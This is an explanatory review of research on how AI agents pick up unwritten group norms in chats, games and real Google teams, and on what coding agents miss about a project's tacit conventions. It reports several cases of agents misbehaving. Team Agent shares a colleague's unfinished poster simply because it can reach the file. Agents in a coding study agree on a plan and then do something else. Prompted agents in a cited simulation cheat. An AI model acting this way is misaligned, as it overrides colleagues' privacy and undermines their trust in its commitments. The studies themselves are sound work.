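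Suppose an analyst joins a team whose members acknowledge each other's messages with a thumbs-up, so she does too. One evening at nine, she sends the whole team a long message. Nobody answers, and the next morning someone teases her about working the night shift. Both reactions are sanctions, which are a group's responses to a broken norm and range from silence or mockery to a direct rebuke. Over lunch, a longtime colleague explains that the last analyst burned out and the manager now hates evening messages, so she doesn't send another.

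| Step | What the analyst does | What an AI agent would need |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Copies the thumbs-up | Attention to how people write as well as what they write |
| Make a small mistake | Writes at nine in the evening | Colleagues who tolerate the mistake |
| Notice the sanction | Understands the silence and the joke | The ability to recognize both as criticism |
| Learn the reason from a sponsor | Listens over lunch | Somebody willing to explain, and a way to use what it hears in private |
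| Protect a reputation | Never does it again | A lasting memory, and some equivalent of caring what the others think |

Newcomers who seek information and build relationships tend to adjust better, according to QIC-WD's summary, and a meta-analysis, *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization*, points to the importance of social acceptance. The textbook chapter *Group Socialization and Pressures* observes that correcting someone who breaks a rule also reminds everyone else of the rule.

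### A group chat with a hidden norm

In *SCENE*, Jacniacki and Bilski (2026) tested how language models handle the first three steps. They put a model into a simulated group chat where everyone else follows a norm that nobody mentions.

Each scenario combines five elements. The first two are an event, such as the release of exam results, and a norm, such as responding to bad news with dark humour. The third is something that prompts the model to act, such as a question addressed to it. The fourth is the one kind of sanction the others use if the model breaks the norm, which may be a disapproving emoji, silence, an indirect remark, a direct rebuke, a change of subject or a mocking imitation. The fifth is whether another participant breaks the norm and receives that sanction before the model has done anything, as happens in half of the possible scenarios.

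A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, writes the scene in two steps. It first invents the setting and the participants without access to the norm, so that they can't reveal it. It then writes secret instructions for the three or four other participants, whom it also plays. The model under test receives the setting, short descriptions of the participants and the conversation so far. At each opportunity it can send a message, react with an emoji or do nothing, for at most eight turns.

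Jacniacki and Bilski's count of 21,952 valid combinations of ingredients can't be right, because multiplying the options gives only 15,288, and excluding invalid combinations can only lower that number. The error doesn't affect the results, because they tested only 200 combinations, running each one five times on each of six models, for 6,000 chats in all.

The 14 norms form seven opposing pairs. One group expects a dark joke after bad news, while another expects sympathy. One group acknowledges a useful document with an emoji, while another finds that dismissive and wants a written reply. A model that always sends a kind, well-written message will fit in with half of these groups without having learned anything about them, but its failures with the other half will show that it hasn't learned their norms.

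### One chat, scored

In one published chat, the hidden norm was to answer factual questions in a word or a line. Claude Opus 4.7 played Julian, an engineer on a team whose website was failing after an update. Julian asked whether the update had touched the code that checks addresses, and Priya demonstrated the norm by answering in eight words that only labels had changed. Later, Priya asked whether the tests were passing, and Julian explained in 15 words why the tests wouldn't catch the fault.

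Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, marked Julian's reply as a breach. Nobody responded to the reply, and Marisol announced a plan to run another set of tests. The judge counted this as a sanction by silence. Julian then gave the cause of the fault in a single line. The judge counted that as a repair, which can be an apology, a retraction or a switch to the group's style.

The main measure is the repair rate:

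repair rate = sanctions followed by a repair within three turns ÷ all sanctions

Julian received one sanction and made one repair, so the rate for this chat is 1/1, or 100%.

This score is generous. Julian's repair is about 20 words, longer than the breach, and Marisol may just have been continuing the work. The scenario also called for someone else to break the norm before Julian's first message, but the published transcript doesn't show this. If this is one of the clearer examples, some of the other repairs the judge counted may have been ordinary follow-up messages.

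A less debatable case came from Llama 3.3 70B, which played Silas, one of a group of friends choosing a holiday cabin. Elara asked whether the kitchen had a real oven. Silas described the oven, the fridge and the room for preparing food. The group's disapproving emoji had no effect, and Silas went on to propose a list of board games and a shared document for more suggestions. The judge counted four sanctions and no repairs.

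A model can also avoid breaking a norm that it hasn't detected. In a chat where people had to mark their jokes as jokes, Gemini 3.1 Pro made no jokes during a software emergency, so it never broke the rule.

### Frontier models, mockery and first names

The second measure tests whether a model learns from watching others. For each chat with at least one breach, X is the number of times other participants demonstrated the norm before the model first broke it, and Y is the share of the model's later actions that broke it again. Julian had seen one demonstration before the first breach and then took three more actions, none of which broke the norm, so X = 1 and Y = 0/3 = 0. The researchers then calculated Spearman's rank correlation between X and Y over all of a model's chats. The correlation runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that the model tended to repeat the breach less often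 in chats where it had seen more demonstrations.

| Model | Repair rate | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.3% | −0.334 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.7% | −0.243 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.9% | −0.045 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.7% | −0.035 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.3% | −0.020 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 57.6% | 0.007 |

Only the two frontier models have a correlation clearly different from zero. The other four, which Jacniacki and Bilski class as open-weight, repaired less often and showed no sign of learning from demonstrations. Age probably explains part of the gap, since Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3 date from 2024, more than a year before the frontier models.

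A negative correlation can arise without learning. If a norm happens to suit a model's usual style, the model will tend to first break it after many demonstrations, and rarely again. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because the open-weight models could have produced the same pattern and didn't.

Models corrected their behavior 80.4% of the time after a direct rebuke and 61.4% after mockery. A mocking group might answer an overlong message by repeating its phrases in capitals, and a model that interprets this as friendly banter may keep writing long messages. The difference is approximate because the judge found that participants used the assigned kind of sanction in only 71.6% of the chats with a breach. The weakness still matters because friends and colleagues often tease people to avoid confronting them.

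In the opposing pairs, models strongly preferred casual language. They complied 99.3% of the time in groups that used first names but only 64.3% of the time in groups that used titles. All six models had this bias, with gaps of 27 to 44 points. They also complied more often when the group wanted written replies instead of emoji (97.1% against 82.6%) and full answers instead of short ones (91.3% against 81.7%), which fits the long-windedness that other researchers have found in conversations with a single user.

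No person took the test for comparison. People miss irony too, and plenty of new employees have been too familiar with the boss.

### Rules that nobody could know in advance

Most of the norms in these chats are familiar to language models. Their training data includes many conversations where people address each other by title and many where they use first names, so a model only has to recognize which kind of group it has joined. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can learn a rule that couldn't have appeared in their training data.

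The newcomer moves around a grid that represents a place such as a café or a clothing shop, among five to nine other figures. It has a task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. The community enforces one of 50 arbitrary rules, such as leaving only by a certain door or queuing in a zigzag. It is always possible to break the rule, but a red X then marks the offender for everyone to see.

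The newcomer has 200 steps to work out the rule. It then does new tasks, half of them in a place it hasn't seen, and can no longer revise its conclusion about the rule. The researchers designed these tasks so that the shortest route always breaks the rule. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes the task without any violations, so an agent that orders, sits down and leaves by the correct door still fails if it cuts into the queue once.

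The best of the models tested, which included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded 55.3% of the time. Models sometimes changed their behaviour after receiving an X, but they learned very little from seeing other figures follow the rule or receive an X for breaking it. Extra training barely improved this. The analyst in the example learned to use a thumbs-up without being corrected. An agent that learns only from its own violations would have to break each of her team's unwritten rules at least once, annoying its colleagues each time.

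Li and colleagues also had 50 people try the game, each with two of the 25 rules, to confirm that people could learn the rules. They report the best human result for each rule. About four people tried each rule, so comparing the best of their results with a model's average would overstate how far the model falls short of an ordinary newcomer.

In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), the newcomer is a small language model that asks two other models for help with exam questions. They discuss the questions with it only if its messages follow a hidden rule, such as writing "brimble" instead of "because". Otherwise, it gets the reply "No response." This is closer to what happens in an office than showing it a red X would be, because people who ignore a message seldom say why.

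The newcomer could look back at its last ten discussions, which included correct uses of the rule, but it still mostly failed to follow the rule. So did a version that used the larger Claude Sonnet. Adding a component solely to look for the rule and rewrite the newcomer's messages to fit it helped, although the results varied a great deal with the type of rule and the model that ran the component.

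Even then, the models could not tell a rule from a habit. In one version, the group required its members to use a certain symbol. Members also used a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish", though nobody required these. One model concluded that every message needed all four. The better a model followed the real rule, the more of these habits it copied, and it kept copying them even when Wynn and colleagues penalized it for doing so. Children also imitate pointless actions, but they do it less when they can see another reason for the action or when they lose something by imitating it.

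The two sets of results are consistent if current models are much better at recognizing a familiar kind of group than at working out a new rule. Most office norms are probably familiar to them, which should make it easier to add an agent to a team chat. An agent would have more trouble inferring arbitrary norms, such as an odd convention for naming files, but those are also the easiest to write down.

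### Five months at Google

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence from real teams. Google put an agent called Team Agent on more than 20 of its teams for five months. The agent had its own account, and teams could give it access to folders, documents and lists of software bugs as they would a colleague. It could also file bugs, arrange meetings or write to people privately without being asked. It produced more than 11,000 responses.

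In June and July 2026, three researchers who had not helped build the agent interviewed 17 people from 11 of these teams, for about 45 minutes each. Eleven of the interviewees were software engineers. Some had used Team Agent for five months and some for a week. The researchers chose people with both good and bad opinions of it, so the interviews show what can go wrong and how people interpret it, but not how often it happens. No team received a new human colleague for comparison.

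One participant had left an unfinished poster in the team's shared folder. When somebody asked how it was going, the participant said it was looking good and added, "I can't wait to show you guys". Most people would take that to mean the poster wasn't ready, but Team Agent treated its access to the file as permission to share it and posted the link.

The agent made a similar mistake with hierarchy when it tagged one team's vice-president in 16 bugs. The vice-president belonged to the team but didn't fix its bugs. A new employee might have done this once, but the study doesn't report whether anyone corrected the agent after the first bug or whether it filed all 16 together.

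Team Agent also treated every file as current. One morning, developers found that it had left a string of comments saying their documents contradicted each other, when these were only older and newer versions. When people brainstormed informally in the chat, it created documents that nobody opened. Its emoji reactions also confused people. On many teams, a reaction to a message means that somebody has seen it or dealt with it, but people had to work out what, if anything, the agent's reactions meant.

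In one incident, an engineering lead told Team Agent to "stop talking" in a channel for the whole team. Team Agent sent the lead a private message saying that, as a team member, it would appreciate getting such feedback "offline". The lead was impressed and shared a screenshot, and another participant concluded, "It has a feeling."

The agent correctly described the norm of criticizing people in private. But that norm protects a person's standing with colleagues, and it is unclear what standing Team Agent had to protect. A public correction would also have told the rest of the team what the agent was now supposed to do. The model may have copied a norm into a situation where it had no purpose, much as the models in the exam discussions copied "velmish".

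None of the other norms the agent broke was obscure. A current language model would almost certainly advise against sharing a colleague's unfinished work without permission if asked. The agent had trouble noticing that the poster was unfinished work of this kind. Similarly, in Wu and colleagues' teamwork tests, models that failed to help had nearly always failed to notice that anyone needed help.

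### What the teams found useful

Participants also praised Team Agent. It summarized long discussions, filed bugs, scheduled meetings and kept track of projects. When a technical lead asked it for a good design document, it retrieved one that a participant had sent a month earlier and that had got lost in the chat, and the lead approved it. Another participant described a bug that the agent had found in a way no human would have tried. One called it a "lifesaver", although the same person described the morning of unwanted comments.

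Some of the agent's social interventions worked. In a channel of 1,500 people, it persuaded two people who were dominating the conversation to continue in a side thread. It also suggested turning one long exchange into a meeting, and a participant was grateful.

On another team, the agent also suggested a meeting during a lively debate, and a participant thought, "no, we're doing fine discussing right here in the chat". A participant also complained that such a suggestion obliges somebody to turn down a meeting with a colleague when neither of them wanted one. A stuck debate looks much like a productive one in the number and pace of its messages, but a person in the conversation can usually tell which it is.

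All of this comes from people's recollections. Qadri and colleagues did not measure how much time the agent saved or wasted, so their study doesn't show whether the lost mornings outweighed the recovered documents.

### An intern with nine managers

One participant compared Team Agent to an intern with nine people telling them what to do. Ethan Mollick, who writes about AI at work, had the same experience with Claude in his team's Slack, where anyone in a channel can give it a task. In *The Organizational AI Gap* (2026), he writes that the team doesn't know who Claude is supposed to be, "and Claude doesn't know either". It might be an assistant to everybody, a peer with its own duties or a coordinator. In practice it takes orders from everyone, starts threads and produces a lot of material.

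Mollick also finds that models underestimate how much people care about not looking stupid in front of colleagues, and fail to predict how reasonable information could start a fight. When Claude needs something, it asks whoever gave it the task instead of finding the right person, and it asks where everyone can read the message. Mollick expects better prompting and organization to help, but doesn't think they will fix the underlying problem.

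This is one practitioner's view of one product on one team, and he gives no counts. He also slightly overstates the Google study. He writes that the agent had a bad habit of contacting senior people about minor problems, but the paper describes it contacting only the one vice-president.

An unclear role is more of a problem if the agent gives way to whoever insists. Wu and colleagues had models negotiate with a teammate over how to divide resources. Frontier models found the best split for the team in 84% of runs with a normal teammate, but met all the criteria for success in only 14% when the teammate pushed, appealed to guilt and threatened to walk away. The models asked about the teammate's needs in 99% of these runs and then accepted the teammate's proposal in 81%.

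In one task, two groups had to divide supplies for a camping trip. Claude Opus 5.5 proposed the best possible split, worth 39 points, but accepted one worth 37 when the other group's leader threatened to leave. Many people would make the same small concession to keep the peace. But a newcomer also has to distinguish the group's disapproval from one member's bad mood. An agent that yields to both may end up following the most vocal member's norms rather than the group's.

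Standing also determines who may enforce a norm. Most teams would think it odd if the analyst, in her first week, told a colleague off. When Team Agent privately objected to the "language" and "mood" of a sarcastic joke, a participant was "freaked" out. Some interviewees thought that only a manager should give such feedback. But an outsider such as an agent has no career to protect, so it can sometimes say what a member can't. One manager could imagine welcoming an agent's feedback after behaving badly in the chat, if nobody else dared to mention it.

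### Who explains things to the agent?

The analyst learned why evening messages were unwelcome because a colleague told her. Fewer people may be willing to explain such rules to an agent. One participant in the Google study said that people will take time to explain things to a junior colleague who needs help, but when an agent needs help, their reaction is "you're supposed to bring value".

Google's privacy rules were another obstacle. To protect what people told Team Agent in private, its developers kept one-to-one conversations out of the information it used in group channels, so private feedback couldn't change how it behaved in the group. One participant pointed out that a human project manager constantly uses things people have said privately, without repeating them. If the rule was already in force when the agent asked for criticism "offline", it couldn't have used that criticism in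 the group.

Relaxing the rule would create a different risk. Some teams used one agent with a single memory in several channels, including leaders-only ones. They worried that it would repeat to 1,500 people something it had learned among 20, and some moved their discussions of job candidates elsewhere. Even engineers can't always tell which information they may pass on, participants admitted, but people who get this wrong usually learn from the embarrassment.

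### Remembering for months

The analyst needed to be told about evening messages only once, but an agent that keeps no memory from one day to the next would need to be told every day, unless somebody added the rule to its written instructions.

Team Agent had a memory for each team, but its users couldn't see how it worked. When one participant told it to respond less often, it agreed, but the participant had "no idea where that updated in her memory". People can't see into a human colleague's memory either, but they can usually tell from the colleague's face whether the message has got through.

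The experiments suggest that memory is necessary for learning unwritten rules, but not enough. The newcomers in the exam discussions could consult ten earlier discussions and still missed the rule. The models in the café kept a permanent record of every violation they had seen but hardly learned from those committed by other figures, so forgetting can't explain the failure. In both cases the model had the information but didn't draw the right conclusion from it.

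Both experiments were also much shorter than the time people spend on a team. The chats with hidden norms lasted at most eight turns and had one norm each. A real team has many norms, some of which apply only to certain people, and they change when somebody leaves or a project goes badly. The Google deployment lasted long enough for an agent to learn some of this. But the researchers interviewed each person only once and didn't compare agents with and without memory, so the study provides no evidence that five months of shared history made Team Agent a better colleague than in its first week.

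### Nothing to lose

People follow norms partly because they care what happens to them if they don't. The analyst wants her colleagues to like her and may need a reference. Qadri and colleagues argue that workplaces hold people accountable in ways that assume they care about their reputation and can feel shame, an assumption they do not extend to an agent. As one participant put it, "it can't reject you".

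It is hard to tell from existing experiments what, if anything, replaces these motives. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) points out that experimenters who study norms among language models usually supply the stakes themselves, for example by telling the models how they will earn points. In one such simulation, agents instructed to be very bold and vengeful cheated almost universally in two of ten runs, and punished those who punished cheating. Such studies show that models can maintain norms, but the norms depend on what the prompt tells them to value. The same applies to the penalty for a red X and to the help with exam questions.

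A team might reasonably not care why an agent stops sending long messages, as long as it stops. Claude Opus 4.7 corrected itself after most sanctions in the group chats, even though it had no goal and no points to gain. The lack of a stake may affect colleagues' trust in an agent more than it affects the agent's behavior. When a person takes care after a mistake, colleagues have a reason to trust the improvement because they can see that the person has something to lose, whereas with an agent they have only its record to go on.

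Several Google teams tried to build such a record. One treated Team Agent like a new employee and gave it small tasks in the team's own chat, where a mistake would do little harm. Another kept it in what a participant called a "walled garden". People who thought it had skipped this stage were less forgiving. "It hasn't earned its space, it has asserted its space," one said. Another had learned not to trust the agent and started ignoring it early on.

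Gradual promotion works with people partly because their abilities tend to go together. A junior engineer who handles difficult bugs well has usually also learned whom to tell about them. A participant noted that this doesn't hold for agents, which can be excellent at debugging and "still get all the social norms wrong". A team will have to test separately whether an agent can be trusted to judge when to contact the vice-president.

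## What is lost when programmers work with AI?

Programmers write down far more of their work than surgeons or firefighters do. A software project normally keeps every earlier version of its code, along with who made each change and often the discussion that led to it. But a newcomer who read all of this might still not know why an odd line is there, which of two methods the team now prefers, who looks after which part, or what kind of change a colleague will approve.

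Some conventions stay unwritten because nobody explicitly decided on them. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (Farrag, 2026) cites 2014 research which found that many coding conventions emerge as a project grows, so working them out requires looking at the whole project. Reviewers' expectations often go unrecorded too. *When CONTRIBUTING Files Fall Short* (2026) describes a tool that extracts them from old review comments to supplement projects' guides for newcomers.

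Written requests leave things out because the people who write them expect to talk them through. According to OpenAI, people working on open-source projects, where anyone can read the code and propose changes, often settled the details of a change in long discussions. As a result, the description of a problem doesn't always match the code that solved it.

### One change, made twice

Programmers keep a project's code in a shared repository. To change it, they submit a pull request, which another programmer reviews and either merges into the shared code or rejects. A coding agent is an AI system that can search the repository, edit files, run the tests and submit the pull request itself.

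Suppose a company makes invoicing software, and a customer asks for dates to appear as "5 March 2026" instead of "2026-03-05". A veteran of six years and a newcomer of one month work on this together at one computer. The newcomer starts writing code to convert the date, and the veteran mentions that the team already has a function for this (local convention). The newcomer then finds that the program also writes dates to a file. The veteran says not to change those, because a large client's accounting system reads the file and accepts only the old format (why the code is as it is). The veteran adds that a colleague in another office maintains the file and would want to hear about any change to it (who owns what). When the newcomer offers to tidy some messy code nearby, the veteran suggests doing that separately, since their usual reviewer sends back any change that mixes two purposes (what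 reviewers will accept).

The newcomer has learned four things in a few minutes without asking about any of them.

Suppose the newcomer works alone with a coding agent. The agent searches the repository and finds the date function, perhaps faster than the veteran would have remembered it. It also finds both places that write dates and changes both, since the request was about dates. All the tests pass, because no test involves the client's accounting system. The agent also tidies the messy code. The newcomer reads the result and sees nothing wrong.

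If the veteran reviews the pull request, they point out the mistake in a comment a day later. Otherwise the client discovers it. The agent could also have avoided the mistake by reading the file's history, if somebody had left a note there six years ago. If the veteran had been using the agent, the second date would probably have survived. The loss in this example comes from the veteran's absence, and it would be much the same if the newcomer had worked alone without AI.

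### What pairs tell each other

Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, compared programming with a human partner to programming with an AI. They randomly assigned 19 computer science students to two groups: 12 worked in pairs, and seven worked alone with GitHub Copilot, which at the time suggested code as the user typed. Everyone had 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. Partners talked to each other, and the Copilot users thought aloud.

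The researchers divided the recordings into episodes, each an attempt to fill a gap in somebody's knowledge. Pairs averaged 35 episodes per session, or 17.5 per person, almost the same as the average of 18 for Copilot users. The pairs' episodes were longer, at 14.4 utterances against 9.4, as one would expect when two people are talking instead of one.

The content of the episodes differed more. With Copilot, 84% of episodes were about the code itself, while human pairs also talked about their tools, the programming language and the task. Pairs asked each other many questions that the partner could answer at once. Copilot users had no such exchanges because that version had no convenient way to ask questions. Current assistants answer questions readily, so this part of the result is out of date.

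Welter and colleagues found a difference in how critically people checked what they heard, which may matter more today. They distinguished episodes that ended in understanding from those that ended in trust, where the person accepted something without fully understanding it, as in "If Copilot says so, it'll be right." The share of episodes ending in trust was more than twice as high with Copilot as in human pairs, who tended to pursue a question until the answer satisfied them.

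Human partners, however, got sidetracked in about one episode in eight, which hardly ever happened with Copilot. Overall, the share of successful episodes was about 12 percentage points higher with Copilot. But the researchers counted trust as a success, so a student who accepted a suggestion without understanding it raised Copilot's score.

Copilot also gave some help without being asked. Most of its users had never worked with the database library and forgot the command that saves changes. When Copilot suggested the command in one function, the students realized they needed it in the others too. A human partner who knew the library would have suggested it as well, but two students who didn't know the library might both have forgotten the command.

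The password manager had no six-year history, absent owner or fussy reviewer, so nobody in either group could pass on the kind of knowledge the veteran had. The experiment therefore probably understates what an experienced colleague contributes. Welter and colleagues suspect that an assistant would pass on less tacit knowledge in a company whose information it couldn't see. The findings are also less certain because one person did most of the classifying, and people who think aloud don't say everything they think.

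Earlier research that Welter and colleagues summarize is also mixed. In an experiment by Imai (2022), programmers with Copilot added more lines of code than those with a human partner, but also deleted more, which Imai took as a sign of lower quality. Fan and colleagues (2025) found that students who worked with an AI were more motivated and less anxious than students working alone, though human pairs had the strongest sense of collaboration. A 2007 analysis of 15 studies found that the benefit of pairing two people declines as they become more expert. Experts may therefore lose less than beginners by replacing a human partner with an AI assistant.

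### A slowdown that no longer holds

Experts have a different problem, because they know a great deal about their project that an AI doesn't. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomized trial for METR with 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged over a million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

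The researchers calculated the effect as

effect = average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI − 1

after adjusting for the difficulty of the tasks. The result was +19%, so a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it. The programmers had expected to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed that they had saved 20%.

Becker and colleagues looked into 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, one of which was that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the repository. A programmer compared it to a new contributor and said that it "doesn't pick the right location to make the edits". Another described a case much like the invoice dates, in which a line had to stay because of an old compatibility problem and the model had no access to that information. The programmers also lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best.

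This explanation rests mostly on what programmers told the researchers. Nobody measured how many of the extra minutes came from missing knowledge, and Becker and colleagues warn against relying on the evidence for any single factor. One programmer's remark also counts against the explanation. When the programmer asked Cursor how the project tested a certain kind of change, it found a function that the programmer "didn't even know existed". In a repository of a million lines, an AI that can search everything will sometimes find code that someone who has worked there for years doesn't know about.

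The trial also had no condition in which a human newcomer helped, and a newcomer might have edited the wrong file too.

The 19% slowdown was measured with tools from early 2025 and no longer holds. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues report on a second trial, which began in August 2025 with 57 programmers. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten who had also taken part in the first trial (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 new participants (from 15% less to 9% more).

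Neither result rules out that AI saved no time, but the true saving is probably larger than measured. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty hours without it. METR (2026) therefore considers the data unreliable, but thinks programmers had probably become faster with AI by early 2026.

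Later evidence also points to a gain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. That figure should be treated with great caution, because programmers in the first trial were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) compared two models instead. People using Claude Fable 5 to speed up a program needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight. Everyone in this pilot study had the same task, so it offers little evidence about work on a project that someone has known for years.

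Programmers still have to supply the project knowledge that an AI lacks, even if they are faster overall. The second trial didn't measure how much time they lose this way. In the survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 57% of programmers said they watched their agent's output and stepped in when needed. The most common reasons for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%). One programmer wrote, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions."

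### What reviewers send back

Reviewers are often the first to see what the agent and its user both missed. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) matched 567 pull requests that people had made using the coding agent Claude Code in early 2025 to 567 that the same people had submitted to the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the agent's pull requests and 91.0% of the others, rejecting 92 and 51 respectively.

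Reviewers rejected pull requests mostly for reasons to do with the project, for example because somebody had chosen another solution or the change was too big to review, and less often because the code was faulty. About 40% of the agent's merged pull requests served more than one purpose, compared with 12% of the human ones, so the agent does seem to tidy up along the way. Of the pull requests that reviewers merged, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the human ones needed no revision, a small difference.

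The seven-point gap is the closest thing here to a measured loss, because the people and projects were the same. But the programmers chose which work to give the agent, and they gave it more testing and code reorganization tasks, so some of the gap may come from the kind of work rather than the agent.

Acceptance rates for pull requests vary too much between AI agents to support a general conclusion. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026), Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues give rates of about 55% for GitHub Copilot's agent and for Devin, 71% for Claude Code, 75% for Cursor and 86% for OpenAI's Codex, compared with 83% for people. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) reports that projects rejected 46% of agents' bug fixes, but that figure excludes Codex, the agent with the highest acceptance rate in the first paper.

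Nakashima and colleagues also read 654 rejected pull requests, 109 from each of the five agents and 109 from people. In 68% of cases, nobody had explained the rejection. People got an explanation only slightly more often than agents did, so both often have to guess what the project wanted. Some rejections had little to do with quality. Almost a third of Devin's were due to inactivity, and Devin closes its own pull requests after a week without a response.

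The researchers emphasize that seven reasons for rejection appeared only among agents, such as the change being too large, but this is weaker evidence of a difference between agents and people than it sounds. Reviewers cited size in 8 of the agents' 545 rejections. If they cited it equally often for people, a sample of 109 human rejections would still contain no example about one time in five.

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) studied merged pull requests as well as rejected ones in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*. Of 353 rejected agent pull requests, 36% had visibly failed, for instance by not passing the tests. Another 31% were rejected for ordinary workflow reasons, such as being a duplicate or an abandoned experiment, and 33% had no visible explanation. A change that worked but broke an unwritten rule could easily have ended up in the last group.

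Reviewers had visibly helped with 15% of 364 merged pull requests. In half of these they gave feedback and the agent revised its work, and in the other half they fixed the code themselves. Their fixes usually added missing tests, corrected settings or brought the code into line with the project's conventions, and left its main function alone. A manager who counted merged pull requests would credit the agent with the reviewers' work. A reviewer who fixes the code without comment also leaves no explanation for the next contributor.

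### Working code that maintainers don't want

A direct test of unwritten standards is to show reviewers code that has passed automatic tests. METR (2026) did this with SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source projects with an automatic grader. Four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 pull requests by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. They would have merged only about half of the solutions that had passed the tests. They objected to some code because it didn't follow the project's standards, but also to changes that broke something else or failed to solve the problem.

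The maintainers also reviewed the human solutions that these projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR's figure of "half" already accounts for this. Maintainers evidently disagree with each other, or with their predecessors, about what is good enough. An agent that has to predict a reviewer's taste is therefore predicting a standard that people in the same project don't fully share.

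METR stresses that the comparison between humans and AI was not equal, because the models had one attempt, while human contributors normally get comments and try again. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. METR expects that better instructions could solve many of the problems.

If agents lack knowledge of the project, reviewers should need to point it out to them more often than to people. Farrag tested this with 92,042 review comments on agents' pull requests. In one comment, a reviewer responded to an agent's instructions for analysing data by recommending another function as "the more common pattern". That function was already in the repository, in a file the agent hadn't touched.

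Such pointers to existing code made up 6.5% of the comments. They were more common in larger repositories, with odds 1.35 times as high for each tenfold increase in the number of files. If 5% of comments contained a pointer in a project with 100 files, about 6.6% would in a project with 1,000. But reviewers gave people's pull requests almost as many pointers, and the increase with size was similar. Farrag found no reliable difference between agents and humans.

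This is the best evidence here against a large loss, though it has two gaps. Many agent pull requests come from the account of someone who knows the project well and may have corrected the agent's work before submitting it. Farrag's method also detects only comments that name a piece of code, so it misses comments like "we don't do it like that here."

There are now more pull requests to review, even if each needs no more help than before. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed work records from 718 firms up to March 2026. After firms adopted coding agents, their programmers added 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests. Reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The increase in finished tasks was too small to distinguish from zero. Chen and Stratton conclude that review has become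 a bottleneck. Their data don't separate extra comments about unwritten rules from those about plain bugs, but reviewers have to deal with both.

### Do programmers ask each other less?

In the invoice example, the newcomer with an agent had no reason to speak to the veteran. If every newcomer worked this way, the veteran would get fewer questions and might not notice what newcomers fail to understand. The newcomers would get working code without learning who maintains what. A senior programmer who is asked where the date function is will often also mention the client who needs the old format, which an agent may leave out.

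The evidence for such a change is thin. Welter and colleagues saw quick questions disappear, but the assistant in their study couldn't answer questions. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, 79% of merged agent pull requests had no visible feedback or corrections, including 165 of 167 by Codex. Farrag cites research at Microsoft that found reviews spread knowledge of a project among the people who work on it, so the missing feedback looks like a lost opportunity to teach. However, Farrag also cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues (2026) in which the typical pull request had no comments on individual lines, whether a person or an agent had written it.

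Other figures suggest more contact. Chen and Stratton found that reviews were longer and had more comments. Farrag summarizes research by Song and colleagues, who found that open-source projects that adopted Copilot spent more time on coordination, especially with people on the edge of the project.

None of these researchers counted questions between colleagues. To do so, they would need a team's chat messages from before and after it adopted an agent, and some record of the questions people ask in person. A fall in questions alone wouldn't prove a loss, because many are about the spelling of a command, and neither side learns much from those. The researchers would also have to find out whether programmers who started with an agent know less about their project after a year than those who started with a mentor.

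### Two agents and one line of code

Agents also have to fit their work to other agents' work. In *CooperBench* (2026), Khatua, Zhu and colleagues gave each of two agents a new feature to build in the same repository. The agents worked on separate copies and could message each other. The researchers then merged the results and ran the tests for both features. Across 652 tasks and five models, the success rate was on average 30% lower than when a single agent built both features. The drop was larger for the strongest models. Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25% of the time, about half as often as one agent alone.

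The agents' messages reduced clashing edits but didn't raise the success rate. Agents left direct questions unanswered, sent information too late to be useful, or agreed on a plan and then did something else. In rare cases they divided the work sensibly, and this often led to success.

These models date from 2025, but a newer one had similar trouble. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, studied agents that receive separate requests from separate programmers. They illustrate the problem with a program that sorts a list. One programmer wants it to ignore capital letters, and the other wants it to be able to sort in descending order. With three invented names, the versions would work like this:

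| Version of the sorting line | Result |
|---|---|
| Original, which puts capitals first | Bob, anna, carl |
| Agent A's, which ignores capitals | anna, Bob, carl |
| Agent B's, in descending order | carl, anna, Bob |
| One line that does both | carl, Bob, anna |

Each agent replaces the original line with its own version, and each version passes its own test. The software that merges them cannot keep both versions, and whichever it keeps, one programmer doesn't get what they asked for. A single line could both ignore capitals and reverse the order, but whoever writes it has to know about both requests.

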